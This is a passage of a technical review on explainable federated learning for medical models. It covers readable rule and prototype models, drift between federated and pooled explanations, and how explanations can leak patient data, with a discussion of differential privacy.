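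Averaging can't help here because the two parties have shares of different inputs. The finished explanation can also reveal data that the federation was meant to keep separate. If the hospital learns that creatinine contributed +0.20, and knows that creatinine's weight is 0.5 and its average is 1.6, it can work out that the patient's value was 2.0. A doctor would normally see a creatinine value anyway, but she might not be entitled to see values from genetic tests or insurance records held by the other party.

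One compromise is to report a single share for all of the other party's inputs. The doctor then learns that the laboratory data raised the predicted risk but not which test was responsible, so she can't spot a mistyped value.

Lopez-Ramos and colleagues found only one explanation method designed for vertical federation. It produces counterfactuals, which describe how a patient's data would have to change to alter the prediction. Counterfactuals are close to the kind of answer the EU Court of Justice suggested in its credit ruling.

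### Rules that several hospitals write together

Hospitals can avoid much of this work by training a model that people can read. The hard part is then the training, because hospitals that learn rules separately will produce slightly different ones. Hospital A might split its patients at age 64 and hospital B at 66, and the combined model would contain two rules when one would be enough.

Wan, Tanioka and Shimokawa (2026), in *Federated Rule Ensemble Method in Medical Data*, deal with this by agreeing on the cut-offs first. They adapt RuleFit, a method that adds up simple rules and ordinary weighted variables. Each rule counts only for patients who meet its conditions. The federated version works as follows:

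1. Each hospital counts how many of its patients fall into each range of a variable, adds noise to the counts and sends them to the server.
2. The server adds up the counts and chooses a short list of cut-offs for each variable, such as the values that divide all the patients into equal groups.
3. Each hospital trains many small decision trees on its own patients, using only those cut-offs, and sends the resulting rules to the server. The server removes duplicates.
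4. The hospitals jointly estimate a weight for every rule and variable, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

The last step produces one model. If each hospital chose its own weights, the hospitals would keep different rules, and the average would contain all of them.

Wan and colleagues applied the method to 371 trauma patients from three hospitals, which contributed 49, 106 and 216 patients. The model uses age, sex, injury severity (scored from 1 to 75) and level of consciousness (scored from 3 to 15, where 15 is fully alert) to predict death. It contains 82 rules. One of the most important applies to patients aged 23 or over with an injury score of 27 or more, and it raises their predicted odds of death by 21 per cent.

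Each rule is easy to read, but the full list is hard to interpret. A 40-year-old with an injury score of 20 who is fully alert meets three of the five most important rules. All three combine an age below about 57 with an injury score below 58, and one adds a condition on consciousness. Together they multiply the odds of death by 0.80 × 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.54. A doctor would have to notice that all three rules reflect nearly the same reason. The other 77 rules may also apply, and the list is far longer than Rudin's limit of about seven items.

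The number of cut-offs controls the length of the list and the accuracy of the model. Wan and colleagues measured this on simulated data from five sites, where the outcome followed a weighted sum in one setting and a more complicated curve in another.

| Cut-offs allowed per variable | Terms, weighted sum | AUC, weighted sum | Terms, curve | AUC, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each site chooses its own | 318 | 0.967 | 408 | 0.970 |
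| 20 | 204 | 0.962 | 210 | 0.951 |
| 10 | 127 | 0.949 | 147 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 93 | 0.901 | 105 | 0.800 |

As the model was shortened to about a quarter of its length, accuracy fell only a little at first and then a great deal, especially for the curve. Even the shortest model had 93 terms.

In fuzzy rule systems, a condition can be partly true. A patient aged 70 might count as "old" to a degree of 0.6 and "middle-aged" to a degree of 0.4. A rule then gives a small formula, such as "if age is old and creatinine is high, the score is 0.02 times age plus 0.7 times creatinine." Lopez-Ramos and colleagues describe a federated version by some of the researchers behind Federated SHAP. Each site writes its own rules, and the server merges them in a single exchange.

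The merged system had more rules on average than the version trained on pooled data, which Lopez-Ramos and colleagues consider a loss of interpretability. More rules do make the entire model harder to audit. The loss is smaller for a doctor with one patient, because the system applies only the rule that fits that patient best, and the explanation consists of that rule and its formula.

Readable rules also let the server detect conflicts between hospitals. If A's rule for old patients with high creatinine gives creatinine a weight of 0.8 and B's gives it 0.4, the server can detect the difference before merging the rules. In a neural network, averaging the weights would hide the same conflict.

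### Prototypes for retinal images

Mensah, Djoumessi and Berens combine prototypes with small trainable modules called adapters to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina (*Prototype-Guided and Lightweight Adapters for Inherent Interpretation and Generalisation in Federated Learning*, MICCAI 2025).

All sites start with the same ResNet-50, already trained on everyday photographs, and never change it. They train only the four adapters, which adjust the network's output after each of its main blocks, and the prototypes. As in Naumova and colleagues' network, the closest matches to the prototypes determine the diagnosis, and a doctor can see which patch of the photograph matched. Sites exchange about 3.8 million numbers per round instead of the 25.6 million in the whole network, which helps clinics with slow connections. During training, a penalty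 keeps each site's adapters and prototypes close to the shared ones.

Mensah and colleagues used photographs from five real clinical sites, with four for training and one for testing.

| Method | Average accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated averaging | 69.52% | 0.756 |
| Adapters without prototypes | 87.58% | 0.884 |
| Adapters with prototypes | 86.82% | 0.869 |

Using the prototypes lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points and AUC by about 0.015. AUC is the safer comparison because the accuracy figures are inflated. At four of the five sites, more than 76 per cent of the photographs were healthy, so a model that always answered "healthy" would score over 76 per cent.

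Because each site keeps adjusting its own copy of the model, the explanations can differ between sites. For one photograph from the main data, all four copies marked almost the same area. On two photographs from an outside collection, two copies highlighted similar regions while the other two varied more. Naumova and colleagues treat such differences as a possible sign of biased data, but a doctor who sees only her own hospital's explanation wouldn't know that the other copies had marked something else.

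### What readable models cost in accuracy

Ducange and colleagues write that readable federated models often predict less well than opaque ones, while Wan and colleagues conclude that federation can largely avoid this trade-off. The two groups are partly discussing different drawbacks.

Wan and colleagues mainly compared their federated rules with the same kind of rules trained on pooled data. With five sites, the federated rules had an AUC of 0.962, against 0.967 for the pooled rules, where the outcome followed a weighted sum, and 0.942 against 0.966 where it followed a curve. These gaps measure the performance lost by federating a model that was already readable, but not the performance a hospital loses by choosing rules over a neural network.

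In the same simulations, the rules beat a federated random forest, which combines too many decision trees for anyone to read in full, by 0.942 to 0.919 when the outcome followed a curve. A plain weighted sum scored only 0.794 on that data, but it reached 0.981, ahead of every other method, when the outcome was itself a weighted sum. The simplest readable model can therefore be the best or worst choice, depending on the data. On the trauma patients, the rules did slightly better than the weighted sum, but Wan and colleagues tested no opaque model there. Each test used only 30 per cent of the 371 patients, so a slight difference means little.

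The retinal study best shows how much performance a model loses when it is made readable, because its two versions differ mainly in the prototypes. Whether a 0.015 loss in AUC is acceptable depends on whether the matched patches mean anything to eye doctors. Mensah and colleagues had not yet asked any, and list this as future work.

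## Whether joint training changes the explanation

Two models can predict equally well while relying on different parts of a scan or a record, so a federation that checks only the accuracy of its joint model can't tell whether joint training has changed the reasons behind the predictions. Researchers call such a change explanation drift. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* uses the term for sites that reach identical predictions from different features. The term also fits a federated and a pooled model whose explanations of the same prediction differ, and most of the experiments compare these two kinds of model.

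Until recently, almost nobody had measured whether joint training changes the explanation. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues reviewed 37 studies dated up to April 2023, and only one, about taxi journeys, had measured how federation affected the explanations. Several groups have since tested the effect on medical images, with conflicting results.

### How to measure drift

Suppose hospitals train a kidney model with four inputs twice, once on pooled data and once jointly. For one patient, the two versions divide the credit for the prediction like this:

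| Input | Pooled model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Creatinine | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Blood pressure | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.6, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation. Another measure is the overlap between the most important inputs. Age and creatinine are the top two in both versions, so the overlap is complete. A third measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, treats the explanations as two sets of proportions, $P$ and $Q$, and calculates how far each lies from their average $M$:

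$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_i + q_i)$$

It runs from 0 for identical explanations to 0.693 for explanations with nothing in common. Here it is 0.024.

The two explanations therefore look identical, nearly identical or only moderately similar, depending on the measure. A doctor who reads only the top line would see age in one and creatinine in the other.

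Researchers often compare two heatmaps by dividing the area that both mark by the area that either marks. If each map marks 100 patches and they share 70, the overlap is 70 out of 130, or 0.54. Structural similarity, which compares brightness and pattern patch by patch, is less strict. *On Vision Transformer Explainability for Personal Protective Equipment Detection* reports an average structural similarity of 0.96 between heatmaps from different sites' models. But two heatmaps that leave most of an image blank can score well on this measure even if they mark different spots.

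### Brain age at 57 sites

The most detailed medical test uses brain-age models, which estimate a person's age from an MRI scan. Doctors may take a large gap between the estimate and the real age as a sign of disease. Fasano, Lombardi and colleagues (*Exploring Explainability in Federated Learning*, 2026) started with a public collection of 3,984 scans of healthy people at 62 sites. They dropped five sites that appeared only in the test data and treated the other 57 as a federation. Some sites had fewer than 30 scans and others more than 700. Many covered a narrow range of ages, and only a few had scanned elderly people.

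They divided the training scans in two ways. One kept each scan at its real site. The other mixed the scans and dealt them out evenly, so that each of 57 artificial sites had 56 or 57 scans and a similar spread of ages. They then trained the same network, with about 11 million weights, once on the pooled data and 14 times by federation. The federated runs differed in how many sites took part in each round and how many passes each site made through its data. Three runs replaced federated averaging with FedProx, which adds a penalty

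$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w_k - w_g \rVert^2$$

to keep site $k$'s weights $w_k$ close to the shared weights $w_g$.

They explained the predictions with DeepSHAP, a fast way of estimating SHAP values for neural networks. It gave every point in each of the 757 test scans a share of the predicted age, and these shares form a map of the scan. They calculated the correlation between two models' maps of the same scan and averaged it over the scans.

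| Training data | Models | Average error in years | Correlation with the pooled model's maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1 | 3.34 | |
| Federated, scans evenly mixed | 5 | 4.32 to 6.61 | About 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Federated, real sites | 9 | 5.81 to 8.71 | Near zero |

A correlation of 0.2 means one map accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in the other. With real site differences, what the pooled model relied on in a scan is almost no guide to what the federated model relied on.

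Federated models trained on the same division of the data produced maps more similar to each other's than to the pooled model's. The maps of some pairs trained on mixed scans correlated above 0.50. Similarity rose when more sites took part in each round, while extra training passes and FedProx made little difference. Maps from models trained on mixed scans were essentially unrelated to those from models trained on real sites.

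Including more sites in each round didn't always improve the predictions. With real sites, the predictions were best when a quarter of the sites took part in each round, so a federation might have to choose between a slightly better model and a more stable explanation.

### How much of the disagreement comes from federation

These correlations are low enough to worry anyone who plans to show such maps to doctors, but they don't prove that federation caused the disagreement. The maps may instead differ because the federated models were less accurate. A model that is off by six years may rely on different features from one that is off by three, whatever the training method.

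Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. The worst model trained on mixed scans had an error of 6.61 years, while the best one trained on real sites had an error of 5.81. Yet the maps from the mixed-scan group slightly resembled the pooled model's, and those from the real-site group didn't resemble them at all. So differences between sites seem to affect the maps independently of accuracy.

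A bigger gap in the evidence is that Fasano and colleagues trained only one pooled model. Neural networks start from random weights and see their training data in random order, so even two pooled models trained on identical data give somewhat different maps. A correlation of 0.15 for a federated model would be a large loss if the maps of two pooled models correlated at 0.8, but if those correlated at only 0.2, federation with mixed data would have changed almost nothing. Training a second pooled model would have shown how much the maps vary without federation.

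Comparing maps point by point is also a strict test. Each map has about 900,000 points, and neighbouring points in a brain scan carry nearly the same information. Two models could both rely on the hippocampus but on slightly different points within it, and their maps would then correlate poorly even though a neurologist would read them the same way. At least 93 per cent of the correlations were statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the maps agree, because with so many points even a correlation of 0.002 is significant.

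The shared background data make the experiment cleaner than a real federation would be. Fasano and colleagues drew 200 background scans from all the sites for each calculation, and acknowledge that this would breach the sites' privacy. Hospitals that did not share scans would have to solve the background problem from the previous section, and any differences between their background scans would add to the drift.

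Fasano and colleagues also added up the shares within 68 brain regions and checked which regions' totals rose or fell with people's real age. In the pooled model, 55 regions did, compared with 61 to 63 in eight of the nine models trained on real sites. The researchers suggest that these models capture brain ageing even better than the pooled one.

That conclusion seems unsafe. SHAP values add up to the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, so some regions' values must correlate with age in any model that predicts it reasonably well. The number of such regions mostly shows how widely a model distributes its predictions across regions. The least accurate model, with an error of 8.71 years, had 62 of them. The paper found no significant difference in the strength of these correlations across the models, and it recommends that specialists judge whether the patterns make biological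 sense.

They advise clinics to standardise how they collect data, so that sites resemble each other more. That would reduce differences between scanners and protocols, but a children's hospital and a memory clinic would still see patients of different ages.

### Tables agree better than images

Explanations of models trained on tables of data seem to change much less under federated training. *Privacy-first health research with federated learning* describes refitting the models from eight published health studies, which had between 159 and 53,423 participants each. The federated models gave odds ratios and coefficients similar to those from pooled data. An odds ratio is how much a factor such as smoking multiplies the odds of an outcome, so it is the explanation in these models.

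A neural network can also keep its ranking of inputs under federated training. *Privacy-aware learning analytics for exploratory behavior through federated and explainable AI* compares models of how students behave on a learning platform. The pooled and federated networks had the same ten most important variables, and the rank correlation was 0.985, or 0.979 when the researchers added noise for privacy. However, these rankings summarise all the students, and two models with identical overall rankings can still differ in their explanations for an individual student or patient.

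The contrast probably arises because a table has few columns and each means something different. If creatinine predicts kidney injury and nothing else in the table carries the same information, every good model has to use it. An image contains many nearly equivalent clues, and small differences in training can determine which ones a network uses.

### A pooled model can be a poor standard

Two experiments outside medicine cast doubt on the assumption that a good federated explanation matches the pooled model's. Both simulated the sites with a setting, usually written $\alpha$, that controls how unevenly the categories are split between them. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the split more uneven.

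*FedXCrop* (2026) covers models that recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves. Heatmaps from the federated models agreed less with the pooled model's when $\alpha$ was 0.1 than when it was 0.5, which fits the brain scan results. But with one of the two heatmap methods, the federated maps pointed to the leaf in 90.0 to 92.9 per cent of cases, compared with 81.6 per cent for the pooled model's maps. A federated map can therefore differ from the pooled model's and be better at locating the leaf. None of the models did much better than chance at locating the diseased spots, which are what a farmer would want to see.

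*Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that detect faked faces. The federated heatmaps overlapped with the pooled model's by 0.513 and 0.547. If the maps mark areas of equal size, they share roughly 70 per cent of what they mark. The researchers then tested faithfulness by removing the highlighted regions and measuring the drop in the model's confidence. The average drop for the federated model was 0.166 when sites were fairly similar and 0.108 when they differed moderately, compared with 0.069 for the pooled model.

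The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.30 to 0.35, and the researchers don't claim to know why the federated models did better. They suggest that averaging many sites' updates may remove quirks that a single training run would keep, or that the pooled model may have been a weak baseline. As *FedXCrop* points out, a removal test measures how easily a model's confidence drops as well as how good its heatmap is. A model whose confidence drops easily can therefore outscore a more stable model that has a better heatmap.

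### Eyes, lungs and wisdom teeth

Another option in medicine is to compare the federated model with doctors. In *Model utility and explainability in federated learning*, Penzel, Scheliga and colleagues (2026) combined six collections of photographs of the back of the eye to simulate a federation with realistic differences between sites. They compared three federated methods with pooled models and with models that each site trained alone. Federation improved results by up to 9.97 per cent over training alone.

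An analysis of what the networks had learned showed that they relied mainly on the vertical cup-to-disc ratio. The optic disc is the spot where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup is the hollow in its centre. Glaucoma damages the nerve and enlarges the cup, so eye doctors treat a cup that takes up most of the disc's height as a warning sign. Explanations of single images agreed closely with maps on which ophthalmologists had marked where they direct their attention. The models were also robust to biases common in eye photographs.

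This is much more encouraging than the brain scan results, but it addresses a different question. Agreement with ophthalmologists shows only that an explanation is plausible. The finding about the cup-to-disc ratio is stronger evidence because it concerns what the models had learned, not only which areas their heatmaps highlighted. The tasks also differ, because glaucoma leaves a well-known sign in one small area that any good model is likely to use, while ageing affects the whole brain, so models can reach a similar estimate in many ways.

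Other medical comparisons rely on comparing images by eye. *FedIHRAS*, a federated imaging system covered in a later section, reports almost no loss of heatmap quality. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) compares federated and pooled models that detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The federated model, trained with added noise for privacy, had an F1 score of 0.716, against 0.857 for the pooled one. (The F1 score combines the share of sick patients a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right; 1 is perfect.) When both models correctly recognised a case, their SHAP maps highlighted the same regions. That is reassuring about the easy cases, but the models' scores differed, so they must have disagreed about some patients, and their explanations are most likely to differ for those patients.

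In *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar*, Rubak, Haghighat and colleagues (2026) used dental X-rays to determine whether the root of a lower wisdom tooth overlaps the nerve canal in the jaw, because pulling such a tooth can injure the nerve. Eight dentists each labelled their own set of images, 5,416 in all, and each set counted as one site. The pooled model reached an AUC of 0.831 and the federated model 0.757, while models trained at single sites averaged 0.672.

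Rubak and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps only by eye and gave no figure for overlap or correlation. The pooled and federated models' heatmaps concentrated on the area around the tooth and the canal, while those of several local models were more scattered. However, they averaged the heatmaps over many patients and cropped every image to centre the tooth. Any model whose heatmaps highlight the tooth would then have an average map with a bright centre, even if they highlighted the wrong side of the root in half the patients. Rubak and colleagues warn that convincing heatmaps can mislead and need numerical checks.

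### Training hospitals to give the same reasons

Some researchers treat drift as a fault to correct during training. The method in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, called xFedAlign, steers sites towards common reasons by repeating these steps alongside ordinary federated averaging:

1. Each site trains a small substitute model to copy the joint model's outputs on the site's own records.
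2. For each diagnosis, the site works out how much each input contributes to the substitute's output, averages this over its patients, keeps the largest contributions and sends a noisy summary.
3. The server takes the median contribution of each input across the sites and scales the results to add up to 1. This is the common reference.
4. Each site goes on training its substitute, with a penalty for straying from the reference.

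The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Site $k$ minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + a\,L_{\text{copy}} + b\sum_{c}\mathrm{JSD}\big(E_k^{c},\, R^{c}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the joint model's error, $L_{\text{copy}}$ the mismatch between the substitute and the joint model, $E_k^{c}$ the site's average explanation for diagnosis $c$, and $R^{c}$ the common reference. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set how much the last two terms count. The average divergence over all sites and diagnoses serves as an index of drift.

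The researchers tested xFedAlign on images, text and tables, with eight simulated sites. On handwritten digits with very uneven sites, the index was 0.110 when sites explained their predictions separately and 0.076 with xFedAlign, while accuracy stayed at 93 per cent. On MRI scans for Alzheimer's disease, the index fell from 0.048 to 0.0018.

The comparison favours xFedAlign somewhat, because the index measures each method against its own reference. The tests in which the researchers changed one setting at a time, again on handwritten digits, also complicate the picture:

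| Setting | Drift index |
|---|---|
| No penalty for straying from the reference | 0.0925 |
| Standard penalty | 0.0841 |
| Double the standard penalty | 0.0793 |
| No noise on the summaries | 0.1330 |
| Standard noise | 0.0843 |

The paper credits the penalty as the main source of agreement, but removing the noise raised the index far more than removing the penalty did. The researchers think mild noise smooths out quirks at individual sites before the server combines the summaries. Noise may also make the reference less distinctive, which would bring it closer to every site without making the sites agree more with each other.

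The Alzheimer's result also includes an unexplained gap in accuracy, which was 77.9 per cent with xFedAlign and 46.4 per cent with ordinary federated averaging. According to the paper, the penalty never changes the joint model's weights, so it can't have caused the gap. Without another explanation, it is hard to know how much of the fall in drift came from the method and how much from comparing two models of very different accuracy.

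The penalty changes only the substitute models that supply the explanations, so two hospitals could end up with more similar reasons for predictions that the joint model computes exactly as before. The explanations didn't become less faithful in the digit tests, where removing the highlighted pixels reduced the model's confidence about as much with the penalty as without it. Nobody has yet shown the same for patients, and the researchers list studies with experts as future work.

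### When patients really differ

If two hospitals explain the same patient's score from the same model, their explanations should normally agree. But xFedAlign compares each hospital's average explanation over its own patients, and these averages can differ without anything being wrong.

Suppose hospital A runs a ward for elderly patients, hospital B runs a kidney clinic, and both use the same joint model. Among A's high-risk patients, age accounts for 70 per cent of the score on average and creatinine for 30. At B the proportions are reversed. The common reference would be 50 per cent each for age and creatinine, and the penalty would push both hospitals towards it, so the result would describe neither group of patients. The paper acknowledges that a single global explanation can misrepresent individual sites.

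Taking the median protects the federation from one hospital that sends false summaries, because a single extreme value hardly moves a median. In the paper's simulated attacks on handwritten digits, when the sites had similar data, false summaries changed 12 per cent of the most important pixels under xFedAlign, compared with 23 per cent under the other methods. But the median gives just as little weight to the unusual summaries sent by the only children's hospital in a federation.

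Disagreement between explanations can also be useful. The method of Naumova and colleagues detects biased data because a hospital can see that its own model relies on the red emoji in an image, for example, while the joint model relies on the heart. A penalty that moved the explanation of the hospital's model towards the heart would have removed this warning and left the bias in place.

A federation therefore needs to know whether a difference comes from the patients, the labels or the model, and it can't tell from the explanations alone. In the dental study, one dentist marked an overlap in 12 per cent of the images, while three others, working from the same public collection, marked one in 36 to 41 per cent. The difference may lie in the images rather than in a labelling habit, because all eight dentists had also labelled the same 50 images, and on those this dentist agreed well with the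 others. Hospitals could check explanations in the same way, by having every site explain one shared set of public or artificial cases. Differences on those cases can't come from the patients, so they must come from the models or the way each site computes its explanations.

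## What explanations can reveal about patients

Hospitals choose federated learning to disclose as little as possible about their patients. Explanations work against that aim because they reveal more than the prediction alone, such as how much each input contributed or which earlier patients resemble this one. Some of that information can be traced to individual patients.

Explanations can put two groups of patients at risk, those whose records trained the model and those who receive its predictions, who may have had no part in the training. The usual attack on the first group is membership inference, in which someone who already has a person's record works out whether the model was trained on it. If HIV clinics trained the model, an insurer with an applicant's blood results could learn this way that he has HIV. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use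 explanations and stress that a defence for one group may not protect the other.

Almost all measurements of what explanations leak come from models trained on pooled data. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) notes that nobody had examined leakage through SHAP values in a federated model of tabular data. Federation probably makes some attacks easier, because every training hospital holds the model's weights and can compute as many explanations as it wants. Hatherley and colleagues add that membership inference is easiest against sites with few records, so small hospitals run the greatest risk.

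### Real patients shown as examples

The clearest leak comes from explanations that show training records. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) trained a logistic regression on 2,000 records of diabetic patients from American hospitals to predict readmission within 30 days. Each explanation listed the training records that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers then requested an explanation of the prediction for each training patient and counted how often that patient's own record appeared in it.

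| Patients | Share of the data | One record shown | Five shown | Ten shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| White | 75% | 32% | 62% | 74% |
| Asian American | 0.6% | 33% | 70% | 95% |
| Children under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is based on about four children in each run, but the pattern makes sense. An unusual patient has few others like her, so her own record strongly influences her prediction. An attacker doesn't need to have a record already, because every explanation includes several real ones.

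Prototypes are safer because they are learned patterns, not patients' images. But software may illustrate a prototype with the closest training image. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) argues that developers must first disguise such images while keeping them intelligible and preserving the evidence for the diagnosis. This is hard with retinal photographs, because doctors need to see the blood vessels, which can also identify the patient. *Translating theory into practice* (Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed, 2023) reports that one group disguised images with a generative model and found several drawbacks when it tried the method on glaucoma.

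### The reference patients behind a SHAP value

In Hospital B's explanation for the 70-year-old, creatinine's share was +0.10. Anyone who knows her creatinine (2.0) and its weight (0.5) can work out the background patients' average creatinine: 2.0 − 0.10 / 0.5 = 1.8. An average over thousands of patients reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

The risk is greater when the background is small and changes. Suppose B's background contains 50 patients and B then adds one. The 70-year-old's share drops from 0.10 to 0.08, so the average must have risen from 1.8 to 1.84. The new patient's creatinine is therefore 51 × 1.84 − 50 × 1.8 = 3.84, which suggests serious kidney disease.

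The studies that Oksuz and colleagues review target the model, its training records or the patient who gets the explanation, so nobody seems to have measured how much background data leaks in practice. Using shared cluster centres or a large, fixed background would prevent the calculation above.

### Gradients and heatmaps

A gradient explanation shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Training makes a model confident about the records it has seen, so small changes to a training patient's inputs hardly affect her prediction, and the values in her explanation are all close to zero. An attacker can therefore guess that a patient $x$ was in the training data if the values in her explanation $\phi(x)$ vary little:

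$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi(x)) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the attacker can set by training similar models.

Shokri and colleagues tested this attack on two hospital data sets, with half of the test patients coming from the training data. The attack beat guessing on Texas hospital stays, which had 6,170 inputs and 100 possible procedures, but not on diabetes records, which had 127 inputs and two outcomes. The Texas model was right for 98 per cent of its training patients but only 52 per cent of new ones, while the diabetes model was right for 64 and 61 per cent. Such a gap is a sign of overfitting, which *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies as a main cause of membership leaks. A federation can check for this gap before it releases any explanations.

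The explanation did not help attackers who knew the correct diagnosis and could calculate the model's error. Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad, two methods that explain a prediction by trying altered inputs, did no better than chance. Shokri and colleagues suspect this is because the altered inputs don't resemble real patients. If so, these methods protect privacy by making explanations less faithful to the model.

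Later attacks are stronger. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that identified 2.2 to 3.7 per cent of the training images, which were everyday photographs, while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 other images. Part of its success came from a better way of querying the model, which also worked without explanations. In a study of brain recordings, adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent.

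The most relevant medical test is more reassuring. Lucieri and colleagues attacked pooled models for skin lesions and diabetic eye disease. In the setting that favoured the attacker, concept-based explanations, which relate a prediction to features that doctors name, such as a type of lesion, made the models up to 16 per cent more vulnerable than heatmaps did. But for skin lesions, the outsiders in that setting came from a different image collection, so an attack could succeed by recognising the collection. When outsiders and training patients came from the same source, every threshold attack had an AUC below 0.60, whatever explanation the attacker saw.

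### Summary plots and rules

Summaries of many patients usually pose the least privacy risk, but some still show individuals. A common type of SHAP summary plot draws one dot per patient, so the only centenarian in a small hospital may be easy to find. The smallest hospital in Wan and colleagues' study had 49 trauma patients, and a rule learned from so few might describe only two or three of them.

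Oksuz and colleagues reject any fixed ranking of explanation methods by risk. Research on simple models that imitate an opaque one supports their position, since it has found that the imitation can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original does. Once a hospital has published the imitation, limiting queries no longer helps protect patients.

### The patient whose score it is

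An explanation can also reveal the patient's data, as in the vertical federation where a SHAP value revealed a laboratory's creatinine result. Oksuz and colleagues report a more general attack that researchers demonstrated on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submits made-up cases to learn how inputs relate to SHAP values, then obtains someone else's explanation and uses it to estimate that person's inputs. If the model is a plain weighted sum and the SHAP values are exact, the attacker can recover the inputs exactly.

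Other attackers inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model had used neither as an input, because other inputs were correlated with them. Heatmaps also helped attackers reconstruct the original images. A hospital that deletes the laboratory values from a letter but leaves in the SHAP values may therefore still reveal much of the deleted information.

### What differential privacy covers

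Differential privacy is the main formal protection for training patients. A training procedure $M$ has it if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing any one patient's record hardly changes how likely training is to produce any particular model. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. To achieve this, developers limit how far each record can move the weights in a training step, then add noise.

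According to *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024), an attacker guessing whether each candidate was in the training data can be right at most 52.5 per cent of the time when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and half the candidates were in the data. Companies often use an $\varepsilon$ above 7, which raises the theoretical limit to over 99 per cent, although such settings may still stop known attacks.

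The protection covers any explanation computed from the private model alone. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) relies on this for models made of decision trees. The protection does not cover the background data, training records that the software displays, or the patient who gets the explanation. Developers can add noise to the explanation itself, but then the same patient gets a different explanation each time, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out. Someone who requests enough explanations may also be able to average out the noise.

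### What the noise does to explanations

*Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (Rust and Søgaard, 2023) proves that the more private a model is, the less any single training record can stand out as the reason for a prediction. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible. If a model trained with a certain record flags a patient 70 times in 100, a model trained without it must flag her at least 63 times, so the record can account for at most about seven of the 70 flags.

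The evidence on heatmaps comes from an experiment by Manna and Sett, who trained three kinds of network on chest X-rays showing pneumonia, tuberculosis or neither. They trained each kind with and without privacy noise, using $\varepsilon$ between 0.4 and 10 for the private models. In almost all cases the private models were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, but their heatmaps barely agreed. With two of the five explanation methods, the private and ordinary heatmaps disagreed on more than 45 per cent of pixels about whether the pixel counted for or against the diagnosis. With the other three, the average correlation never exceeded 0.32. Manna and Sett used only one ordinary model of each kind for comparison, so, as with the brain-age maps, some of the disagreement may come from retraining and not from the noise.

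Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues provide the main federated evidence in *The privacy-explainability trade-off* (2024). They trained 128 models on 11 data sets, some with noise, some with federated averaging and some with both, and applied nine explanation methods. The table gives the accuracy for skin lesions with four simulated sites, and shows $\varepsilon$ in brackets.

| Network | Pooled | Pooled with noise | Federated | Federated with noise |
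|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.1% | 71.1% (4.7) | 82.2% | 70.9% (8.1) |
| NFNet | 90.2% | 77.2% (14.6) | 86.9% | 71.4% (18.3) |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 69.6% (14.0) | 81.9% | 68.8% (30.7) |

Noise made explanations harder to interpret and sometimes less faithful, while federated averaging often made them easier to interpret. Combining the two reduced the harm from noise. Explanation methods that alter the inputs were affected least.

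There are three reasons for caution. "Easier to interpret" here means that neighbouring points on a map have similar values, and no doctor judged the maps. In the image experiments, the federated models with noise had a larger $\varepsilon$ than the pooled ones, so weaker privacy may explain part of the softening. The simulated sites also had similar data.

Pretraining on suitable data reduces the accuracy lost to differential privacy. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), the AUC of a network pretrained on everyday photographs fell from 0.888 to 0.745 at an $\varepsilon$ of 1.0, while the AUC of one pretrained on the medical collection MIMIC fell from 0.900 to 0.839 at a stricter $\varepsilon$ of 0.7.

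In Lucieri and colleagues' easier setting, some attacks worked better on the models with differential privacy than on the ordinary ones. Differential privacy hides single records but not the general character of a collection, which those attacks may have detected. Hatherley and colleagues also warn that differential privacy can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups of patients. The small groups whose records are easiest to expose may therefore lose the most accuracy.

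### Hiding updates from the server and the auditor

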